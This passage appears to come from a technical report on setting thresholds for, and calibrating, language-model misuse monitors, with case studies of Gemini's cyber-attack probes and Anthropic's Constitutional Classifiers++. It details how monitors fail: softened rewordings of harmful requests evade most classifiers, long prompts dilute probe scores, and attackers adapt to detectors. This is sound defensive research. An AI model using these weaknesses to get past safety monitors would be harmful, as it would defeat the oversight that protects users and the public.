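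Dependence causes larger errors when adding up LLRs across messages than when combining two detectors, because there are so many messages. A pharmacist may ask about poisons every day, and a novelist may write about murder for months. Suppose the LLRs of any two messages from the same account have a correlation of only 0.05 within each class. For 100 messages, the sum has to be divided by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A total of 10 then becomes an LLR of 1.7, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 22,000 to about 5. An operator who ignores this and flags totals above 6.91 has a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 0.008% if the messages were independent. In a million accounts, that is about 61,000 false alarms instead of 78.

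Collecting more messages does not help much, since any number of them provides at most as much evidence as 1/0.05 = 20 independent ones. Ville's inequality no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm either, because the expected likelihood ratio of a harmless account's next message, given the earlier ones, can exceed 1. For about one harmless account in six, the persistent part of the score is high enough that the total LLR rises on average, so the monitor will eventually flag every such account.

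Short-lived dependence is less serious. If only neighbouring messages resemble each other, evidence accumulates more slowly but can still grow without limit. A developer can reduce this dependence by scoring whole conversations instead of single messages.

When messages from the same account remain dependent over time, the safest approach is to treat each account, rather than each message, as one case. The developer calculates the total for each labelled account and calibrates it as a raw score, separately for short and long histories. The developer then checks the false-alarm rate using the highest total that each harmless account ever reached. The sample size is the number of accounts, so a million messages from 500 accounts provide only 500 cases, which is too few to verify a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

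A correct account-level alarm may not show where the harm is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks where an attacker splits a harmful job into steps. In that benchmark, monitors that judged an agent's actions placed their first flag within the harmful part in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases. A reviewer may therefore have to read much of the history, and the cost of a false alarm should include that time.

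## When the base rate or the traffic changes

Every threshold so far depends on a base rate, a population of non-targets and a population of targets, and all three can change once a detector is in use. If only the base rate changes, the log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) remain correct and the operator just needs to move the threshold, but a change in either population makes the LLRs wrong.

### A change in the base rate alone

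Label shift is a change in the base rate alone, with both populations unchanged. In the running example, with a cost ratio of 10,000, a fall in the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million raises the Bayes threshold η from 2.30 to 4.61. Leaving the threshold at 2.30 would then give a normalised cost of 1.40, which is worse than never flagging anything. Raising it to 4.61 reduces the cost to 0.63.

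Flores and colleagues consider the label shift assumption reasonable in medicine when the observed features are effects of the disease, because a disease tends to look the same however common it is. In monitoring, whatever changes the base rate often changes the cases too. A widely reported poisoning might prompt a few more harmful questions about poison and many more harmless ones. A larger share of the harmless traffic would then be about poison, so moving the threshold would not be enough.

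The operator may know only a range for the base rate, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. At the same cost ratio, η then lies between 0 and 4.6, and Flores and colleagues point out that the scores need to be calibrated only within that range. A rough estimate is often good enough, because a twofold error in the base rate moves the threshold as far as a twofold error in the cost ratio, which raised the total cost by only 6% to 8%.

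### Estimating the base rate from flags

The share of cases a detector flags is not the base rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the standard correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the base rate π gives

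π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of conversations and has a detection rate of 80%. The formula gives a base rate of about 6 in 100,000 if the false-alarm rate is 0.045%, zero if it is 0.05%, and about minus 6 in 100,000 if it is 0.055%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that the formula often produces negative values, and criticises it for treating the error rates as known when testers have to estimate them from data.

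Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 0.045% from one of 0.05% takes a very large sample. Even with 800,000 harmless conversations, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends about 0.005 percentage points either way, so the uncertainty in the base rate is about as large as the base rate of 6 in 100,000. A random sample of 800,000 conversations would contain about 50 harmful ones, and anyone who labelled the whole sample could simply count them.

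Reading some of the flagged conversations is much cheaper. If 50 out of 500 randomly chosen flags turn out to be harmful, the precision is 10%, and

π = flag rate × precision / TPR = 0.05% × 10% / 80%

This is again about 6 in 100,000, with an interval of roughly 26% either way, not counting uncertainty in the detection rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a related approach to count police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. Only about one report in a thousand does, so almost any false-alarm rate makes the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only within the reports that a first screen picked out, 78% of which were genuine. Cases that the first screen missed stay uncounted unless the screen's detection rate is known.

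No correction can recover cases from a detector that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the error rates. For batches in which the judge reported defects, the study estimates that a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate between 29% and 56%. It presents this range as only illustrative, because the detection rate of about 20% was measured per type of defect and the reported rate per turn of conversation.

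A correction based on past error rates also assumes that those rates still hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) contrasts the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which makes this assumption, with PPI++, which instead needs a labelled sample from the population being measured. PPI++ takes the share of targets in that sample and adjusts it for the difference in flag rate between the sample and a larger unlabelled set. The adjustment helps little when events are rare. In the example above, even unlimited unlabelled traffic would make the variance only about 8% lower than that of the plain count.

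### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

Flags discard most of the information in a score. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed a method in 2002 that uses the whole score and needs no new labels. Their paper, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, concerns classifiers trained on a different mix of classes from the one they meet in use. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out its steps, which for two classes and likelihood ratios LR are:

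1. Start with a guess for the base rate π, such as the share of targets in the training data.
2. Calculate each new case's probability of being a target, π × LR / (π × LR + 1 − π).
3. Take the average of these probabilities as the new π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm for finding the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated.

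When events are rare, calibration errors can overwhelm the base-rate estimate. If every likelihood ratio in the running example is ten times too high, the algorithm settles at a base rate of about 11%, although the true rate is 0.001%. The inflated ratios make some harmless traffic look harmful, and the algorithm has no labels to correct the error. Even with perfect LLRs, if 100 of ten million conversations were harmful, the estimate of that count would have a standard error of about 66.

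The calibration step therefore needs an offset. The 2019 study found that temperature scaling, which has none, left the average predictions systematically different from the true class shares on CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten equally common classes. According to the 2026 study, EM with calibration methods that correct this bias has consistently done better than methods based on classifiers' error rates. A linear conversion from scores to LLRs already includes an offset, but that offset would have to be extremely accurate when only one case in 100,000 is harmful.

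### Labelling a weighted sample

A more dependable way to measure a rare event is to label new cases and use the detector only to choose which ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system, which has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. The probability of drawing an item is proportional to

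number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item some chance of being drawn, even one with a very low score. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its probability of being drawn, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 items, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance counts as 100,000. On average, this cancels the preference for high scores. The risk score affects the estimate's precision but doesn't bias it.

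For the same number of labels, weighting by score increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the rule. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Using the square of the score narrowed the interval by a further 15%, but using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few heavily weighted items dominated. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much worse at separating the classes, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%.

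Harmful cases that a detector scores low are still hard to count. In the running example, 23 of the 100 harmful conversations fall below the threshold of 2.30, among 9.88 million harmless ones. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from below the threshold has about a 2% chance of containing one of the 23, which would then add about 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful conversations. The other 98% of samples contain none, so the estimate is almost always too low, even though the method is correct on average.

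Labels can also be wrong. Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of its marks are false alarms, and the measured rate is about 90% too high even if the model misses a tenth of the violations. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that limit is one false alarm per million negative cases, so people would have to check every case the model marks.

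### Published estimates of rare conversations

The base rate can differ greatly between users and messages, as OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations show. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. An operator who used the weekly user rate to set a threshold for messages would overstate the base rate of psychosis or mania sevenfold and set η about 1.9 too low.

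The company warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. The lowest rates are the least reliable, because a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per message would, without correction, produce an apparent rate of 0.01% even if no such messages existed. A tenfold difference between two published rates may therefore come partly from how they were measured, and an operator should work out thresholds for both before relying on either.

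### When harmless traffic changes

A new population of non-targets changes the denominator of every likelihood ratio. In the running example, if the share of crime fiction among harmless conversations rose from 1% to 5%, the likelihood ratio at a raw score of 5 would fall from about 1,200 to 240.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured such a change between two large collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. He set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts, although both samples had passed through the same filters. Sampling error can't explain this, since a count of 100 flags has a relative standard error of only 10%. One visible difference between the samples is language, as 46% of the WildChat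 prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts.

If the detection rate stayed the same, the LLR of a flag would be 0.7 to 1.3 lower on the LMSYS prompts. To bring the false-alarm rate on those prompts back to 1%, Karne needed thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. The statistical guarantees for thresholds set from harmless traffic don't cover such a change in traffic.

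False-alarm rates can differ far more between specific kinds of harmless request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) set the threshold of a linear probe on harmless requests that contained alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The models themselves refused only about 4% of those requests. A single overall false-alarm rate averages over such differences, so it can change when the mix of requests changes.

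Companies can usually correct quickly for a change in harmless traffic by recalculating the false-alarm rate from recent traffic, but correcting for a change in the targets is much harder.

### When the harmful cases change

Karne's main experiment tested whether monitors catch the requests that matter most, those the protected model would answer. He took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and produced an indirect, a plain and a blunt version of each. Language-model judges checked that the versions kept the same intent, and two people checked a sample. Karne drew eight replies to each version from the main model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the plain ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

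The seven monitors were four language-model classifiers, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations on a prompt with its average activations on known harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives their detection rates on the indirect versions at the 1% threshold. The last column covers the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered in a softer version.

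| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests it answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Despite the softer wording, two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of the 344 requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what rare-event monitoring requires, Qwen3Guard and the attention probe caught none of the answered indirect requests.

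An LLR that is perfectly calibrated for one set of targets can be wrong for another. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of the blunt requests, 15% of the indirect ones and 4% of the indirect ones that the model answers. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 94, 15 or 4 (an LLR of 4.5, 2.7 or 1.4), depending on which requests count as targets. A developer who calibrates on a benchmark of blunt requests gets an LLR of 4.5, but an operator who wants to stop harmful answers needs the LLR of 1.4.

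The correct targets depend on the action. For blocking an answer, a request the model would refuse anyway hardly counts as a target, because missing it does little harm. But a refused request is still evidence about the user when the goal is to find malicious accounts.

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 requests and tested it on the rest. Its detection rate on the indirect requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 98%, but it flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data cut that figure to 1.1% and lowered the detection rate to 89%. This version flagged 9% of harmless questions containing violent words, compared with 0.4% for the original classifier. Retraining a detector for new targets thus changes its scores for harmless cases too, so the developer has to recalibrate it from scratch.

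Mishra and colleagues tested whether a monitor that reads a model's activations detects more harmful requests than the model's own refusals do. They compared 15 models and 38 ways of reading activations on 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 of them harmful. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, so that neither had an advantage from flagging more. The median false-alarm rate was 4.5%, and the models refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests.

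Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests when it read the activations at the end of the user's request, and 44% when it read them just before the reply, where they also reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse. At that later position, its median gain over refusal was 7.4 percentage points. This is smaller than the difference between their median catch rates, 44% and 32%, because each median is taken separately over the models. Latent Guard flagged about 94% of the harmful requests the model refused and 18% of those the model answered, which agrees with Karne's finding.

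Even this gain is partly an artefact of how Mishra and colleagues identified refusals. They searched for typical phrases, and when they checked 135 supposed answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. Of the 38 methods, only those whose scores closely followed the model's own refusals clearly outperformed those refusals. Such a monitor is a second detector correlated with the model's refusals, and it adds least where the model's own judgement fails.

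Neither study would have found these weaknesses with ordinary test data. On requests like those used in training, all of Mishra and colleagues' activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, the original Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, below the 0.75 of a simple word-count classifier.

### Adversaries choose their cases

In medicine, the distribution of targets may drift, but not through deliberate evasion of the test. People who want to misuse a system, however, can learn what its detector catches and change what they do. The numerator of the likelihood ratio then depends on the detector and its threshold, so there is no fixed target distribution to calibrate against.

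A developer can instead calibrate for the worst case by listing the plausible kinds of target, calculating each rule's expected cost on each kind, and choosing the rule whose highest expected cost is lowest. The least favourable distribution is the mix of these targets that is hardest for any detector. When one exists, the best rule against it also has the lowest worst-case expected cost over the whole list.

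In the running example, suppose the raw scores of harmful conversations are centred on 3, or on 2 if the people writing them adapt. The LLR for a raw score s is 3s − 4.5 in the first case and 2s − 2 in the second. The table compares the raw thresholds that these formulas give at a Bayes threshold of 6.91.

| LLR fitted to | Raw threshold | Normalised cost if scores centre on 3 | Normalised cost if scores centre on 2 |
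|---|---|---|---|
| Targets centred on 3 | 3.80 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Targets centred on 2 | 4.45 | 0.93 | 0.997 |

The cautious fit never has a higher error cost than flagging nothing, but it gives up half of the possible saving if nobody adapts. It also shows that this detector is nearly worthless against the harder targets at such a high threshold. The operator would not learn this from an average over both kinds of target.

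The guarantee covers only the kinds of target on the list. If the developer keeps adding targets that are harder to detect, the rule will eventually flag nothing, because some imaginable targets look exactly like harmless traffic. The developer therefore has to judge which targets are plausible and how hard it would be to disguise them that well.

Recalibrating on past alarms can make calibration worse. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, every confirmed target is one the detector caught, so an LLR fitted to those cases overstates the detection rate. Each round of recalibration would then repeat the error, because the targets the detector misses stay out of the data.

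### Calibration by condition

A straight-line conversion can include a term for the conditions of a case, such as the length of a conversation. Length matters for monitors because some probes fail on long contexts. In *The Distributions of Uncalibrated Speaker Verification Scores*, Cumani and Sarni (2023) model how the whole distribution of scores changes with recording duration, which gives a curved conversion for each pair of recordings. In their tests, this improved both calibration and accuracy over existing methods.

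Their analysis also shows why checks on non-targets alone can miss a change. For a standard scoring model, they compare the voices in the training data with those scored in use. If the new speakers are harder to tell apart but the overall spread of the voice measurements stays the same, the non-target scores keep the same distribution. Only the target scores change, which makes the likelihood ratios wrong.

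In *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues fit a separate conversion for each pair of recordings. Their method selects calibration recordings made in similar conditions and fits a line to them, keeping it close to a line fitted to all the data. If it finds fewer than 20 sufficiently similar target pairs, it rejects the pair and gives no LLR. They considered reporting an LLR of 0 instead, but this could be far from the correct value.

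Calibration loss here is the relative increase in the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) over a conversion fitted to matching data. When the calibration set included recordings from all the test conditions, the average loss fell to 2% or less, from 32% with a single conversion, and the reject option excluded 16% of cases. The rejection rate rose to 82%, as it should, when all calibration data resembling the test condition was removed. On a separate collection from the FBI, with partly mismatched calibration data, the method rejected 29% of cases and greatly reduced the loss on most of the others.

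The method failed on very clean recordings. In one such condition, with no matching calibration data, it rejected only 13% of cases, although the calibration loss on the rest exceeded 100%. In a clean condition of the FBI collection, it rejected 17% and the loss remained extremely large. Ferrer and colleagues suspect that the similarity model was trained mostly on degraded recordings. A reject option depends on its measure of similarity, which can miss differences that its developers didn't anticipate.

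A court can proceed without a voice comparison, but a monitor must still decide how to handle a conversation it rejects. Treating the conversation as harmless would let people evade detection by writing in an unfamiliar way. Sending it to a reviewer is safer, but rejecting just 1% of ten million conversations would mean 100,000 reviews. In most cases, the practical choice would be to use a more expensive detector that has calibration data for such conversations.

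Having few targets also limits how many conditions a developer can calibrate separately. At 20 targets per condition, 100 targets are enough for at most five conditions. With fewer targets, it makes more sense to fit one slope to all of them and use the plentiful harmless traffic to check the false-alarm rate in each condition.

### Detecting loss of calibration

Operators need to notice when a conversion has stopped working. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt the cumulative sum method (CUSUM) for this purpose. The operator first chooses a kind of miscalibration worth detecting, expressed as a change in the odds:

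changed odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

After each case, the chart divides the probability of the actual outcome under the changed odds by its probability under the stated odds, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. It signals when the total passes a limit found by simulation.

A change in δ alone multiplies all odds by the same factor, as a change in the base rate does, so the operator may only have to move the threshold. A change in γ means that the LLRs are too far from zero or too close to it, so the developer has to refit the conversion.

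In simulations with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chart raised a false signal after an average of 205 to 234 time steps. When Franck and colleagues doubled or halved δ or γ, it signalled after 14 to 43 time steps. They also trained a classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it planes or birds. The chart gave no signal during 8,000 images of other types, then signalled after 47 images of planes and birds.

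The chart needs the true outcome of every case, which is a serious obstacle when events are rare. If harmful conversations doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000, each labelled conversation would add only about 0.000004 to the total on average, so reaching a limit of 5 would take about 1.3 million labels. Labelling only the conversations flagged at a threshold of 2.30, where precision is 0.066%, would reduce this to about 20,000, but the chart could not then detect changes among conversations below the threshold.

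Changes in harmless traffic are easier to detect, because almost all traffic is harmless and its scores need no labels. If a threshold normally flags 1% of conversations, a jump to 2% is clear after about a thousand conversations. Reading a few dozen of the flagged conversations then shows whether harmful ones caused the rise. Pinterest similarly checks sudden increases in its measured rates. According to Dobi and colleagues, staff relabel the same sample and have experts review the items that most affect the estimate before they accept the increase as real.

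Changes in the targets hardly affect the flag rate. If the average score of harmful conversations in the running example fell from 3 to 2, an operator using a threshold of 2.30 would catch 39 out of 100 instead of 77. The flags also include about 117,000 false alarms, a number that varies by about 340 from sampling alone, so the loss of 38 flags would be too small to detect in the total. Reviewers who read every flag would notice fewer harmful conversations, but a fall in the base rate would have much the same effect.

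The scores of the conversations they do find can help tell the two apart. With the original targets, just over a quarter of those caught would have raw scores above 3.80, compared with about one in eleven after the change. The reviews don't include harmful conversations that stay below the threshold, so the operator also has to label some cases below it.

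## Thresholds in deployed monitors of language-model misuse

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed account of a monitor for language-model misuse. Neither monitor converts its scores into log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), but both companies had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. Google DeepMind chose weights for the error rates, while Anthropic fixed the share of ordinary conversations that its monitor may refuse.

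### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests look much like those from people defending computer systems, and both resemble everyday programming questions. The results informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but the published error rates are for the research versions.

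The table shows which kinds of prompt the team used at each stage. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Benign security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary, very long | no | no | yes |
| Attacks, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | yes |
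| Attacks in very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks | no | no | yes |

For each probe, the team picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on benign security questions a weight of 2. Only ordinary short prompts (8,283 of them) and short attacks (483) were available at that stage, so the quantity to minimise was

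(50 × FPR + 5 × FNR) / 55

This is proportional to FNR + 10 × FPR, and the Bayes threshold on a true LLR would be log 10, or 2.30. Kramár and colleagues could find the corresponding threshold on their own scale without an LLR, by trying every threshold on the labelled prompts.

They say they weight false alarms heavily because attacks are rare. Even so, at an assumed base rate of 1 attack in 100,000, weighting the false-alarm rate only 10 times as heavily as the miss rate implies that one miss is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms.

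The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold because the data used to choose it contained no security questions. It affects only the final test score, where it is meant to express that occasional false alarms on such questions are acceptable. It does so only if security questions make up more than about one in 26 harmless prompts, the share at which the two kinds of false alarm count equally. If they make up 1%, treating every false alarm equally would give ordinary prompts 99 times the weight of security questions. The ratio of 50 to 2 then treats a false alarm on a security question as about four times as bad as one on an ordinary prompt, contrary to the stated aim.

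### Error rates under two sets of weights

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. This produced few false alarms but let so many attacks through that they raised the weight to 5 and published the earlier results in an appendix. If the score were a true LLR, the original weights would correspond to a threshold of 3.91. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, they would also make a miss as bad as 2,000 false alarms. In effect, the team worked out what cost ratio they wanted by looking at the errors that the first one produced.

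The table compares the probe selected for further experiments with a simple linear probe and with two language models prompted to classify the same text. The last two columns give the normalised cost for ordinary short prompts and short attacks, on a scale where a monitor that never flags anything scores 1.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Cost if FPR counts 10 times | Cost if FPR counts 50 times |
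|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe, weight 5 on misses | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Selected probe, weight 1 on misses | 0.21% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe, weight 5 on misses | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Each version of the selected probe has the lower cost under the weights used to set its threshold. This was expected but not guaranteed, because the ordinary prompts used to choose the threshold were unrelated to coding, while those in the final test were all about coding.

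In ten million prompts with 100 short attacks, moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one would catch about 8 more attacks and add about 49,000 false alarms, or 6,000 for each attack. That is between the 2,000 and 10,000 false alarms at which the two sets of weights value a miss. (The comparison is approximate. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error, so the two rows may describe different trained probes.)

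The better threshold depends on how recognisable the attacks are. Kramár and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite attacks so that they were harder to recognise. The selected probe missed 42% of these disguised attacks at the lenient threshold and 70% at the strict one. If all 100 attacks were disguised, the lenient threshold would catch 27 more of them, with about 1,800 more false alarms for each extra attack caught. Even an operator who considers a miss only as bad as 2,000 false alarms should then prefer the lenient threshold, although the strict one was better for easily recognised attacks.

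The two prompted models answer only yes or no, so their error rates are the same under both sets of weights. An operator who wants fewer false alarms from Flash has to change its instructions. The team wrote eight alternative prompts, some with more detail and some much simpler. These traded one kind of error for the other, and none reduced both kinds relative to the original prompt.

### Very long prompts

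Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, Kramár and colleagues surrounded short requests with whole codebases. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained the probes in this table only on short prompts, except in the last row.

| How the probe combines the tokens | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
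| Plain average (linear probe) | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 components | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The average of per-token scores over a 900,000-token prompt barely changes when a few dozen of those tokens contain an attack. The maximum tends to rise with prompt length even when there is no attack, because every additional token is another chance of a high score. With either method, how strongly a given score indicates an attack depends on the length of the prompt, so a threshold chosen on short prompts is wrong for long ones.

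These figures don't show whether the threshold was badly placed or the probe can't recognise long attacks. The probe that flagged 82% of long harmless prompts missed no attacks, and a higher threshold for long prompts might have given it acceptable error rates. An LLR conversion with a term for length would make that adjustment, and a developer who only wants to cap false alarms could set a separate threshold from long harmless traffic. The team instead changed how the probe combines tokens, which worked well without long training data. Training on long prompts achieved similar error rates but cost 22 times as much.

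The false-alarm rate of 1.2% comes from 10 flags on 812 prompts, so the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.3%. The difference from the 0.7% measured on short prompts could therefore be due to chance, but the failures of the other probes are far too large to be.

### Deferring uncertain cases to a language model

The probe can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases that score between a lower and an upper threshold. Kramár and colleagues find the two thresholds directly from labelled prompts:

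1. Sort the prompts by probe score and start by sending all of them to Flash.
2. Let the probe take over from either end, clearing the lowest-scoring prompts or flagging the highest-scoring ones. At each step, choose the end where the change adds the least weighted error per call to Flash saved.
3. Stop when the weighted error is lowest, or when the number of calls fits the budget.

To avoid getting stuck on noise, the method replaces each end's error curve with its lower convex hull, much as the pool adjacent violators algorithm does for an ROC curve. Points between two corners of the hull require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. The point with the lowest error never requires a random choice, which helps security because a user could resubmit a prompt until a random choice went in their favor.

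A cascade had a lower weighted test error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, but the error bars are wide and overlap. The study is inconsistent about the share of prompts that the cascade with the lowest error sent to Flash, giving 8% in one place and about 3% in another. At ten million prompts a day, that would be 800,000 calls or about 300,000. The share on real traffic would probably differ from both, because more than a third of the test prompts were attacks.

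Flash's answer replaces the probe's score instead of adding to it. In general this discards evidence, but the loss can be small when the second stage only answers yes or no. Flash's error rates on short prompts give a yes an LLR of 5.9 and a no an LLR of −2.5. If the two detectors' errors are independent and the Bayes threshold is 2.30, adding the probe's LLR would change Flash's decision only if that LLR were below −3.6 or above 4.8. The system can decide those cases without Flash.

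### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's monitor screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its second stage gives a graded score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares several designs, setting each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the conversations in the WildChat collection. The paper calls this step calibration, but it fixes only one point on the scale and doesn't establish what the other scores mean.

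The final system has two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic as a shadow deployment, which measures a system's behavior without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 cases it received.

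The two thresholds have different purposes. In an earlier version of the cascade, with a small language model as the first stage, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. It set the second so that the second stage, used alone, would meet the 0.1% limit on WildChat. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some computation, whereas one at the second interrupts a user. Assigning different error costs to the two stages would lead to the same arrangement, but Anthropic did not state any costs.

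The final score is a weighted average, so even if its inputs were LLRs, it would usually be too close to zero. This does no harm here, because Anthropic sets the threshold on the final score by counting refusals, so rescaling the score would move the threshold with it. The ranking matters more, and in tests on about 7,000 conversations with hired attackers, equal weights were close to the best. The combination worked better than either part because the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

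The table compares the four systems in the paper. A serious vulnerability is an attack method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
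| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is too large to doubt. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it depends on only a few events. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original Constitutional Classifiers, whose 2025 paper reported 0.38%. The drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the new paper gives for its own version of the earlier design. The cascade of two language models refused fewer queries than the final system. The rates also come from different periods and measurements, since Anthropic counted the deployed systems' refusals in the first week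 after launch rather than over a month in shadow mode. A difference between 0.036% and 0.050% may therefore reflect the traffic as much as the classifier.

The 0.1% limit did not carry over exactly to production either. The single exchange classifier, with its threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, refused 0.038% of production queries. Refusals stayed under the limit this time, but Anthropic could have used a lower threshold and caught more attacks without exceeding it.

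### Why a flag rate is not a false-alarm rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* defines its 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all production queries refused. Anthropic's summary describes the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false-alarm rate. Only the first definition counts attacks that the system correctly refused. The table uses the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to show what a flag rate of 0.05% implies at different base rates, assuming the system detects 90% of harmful queries.

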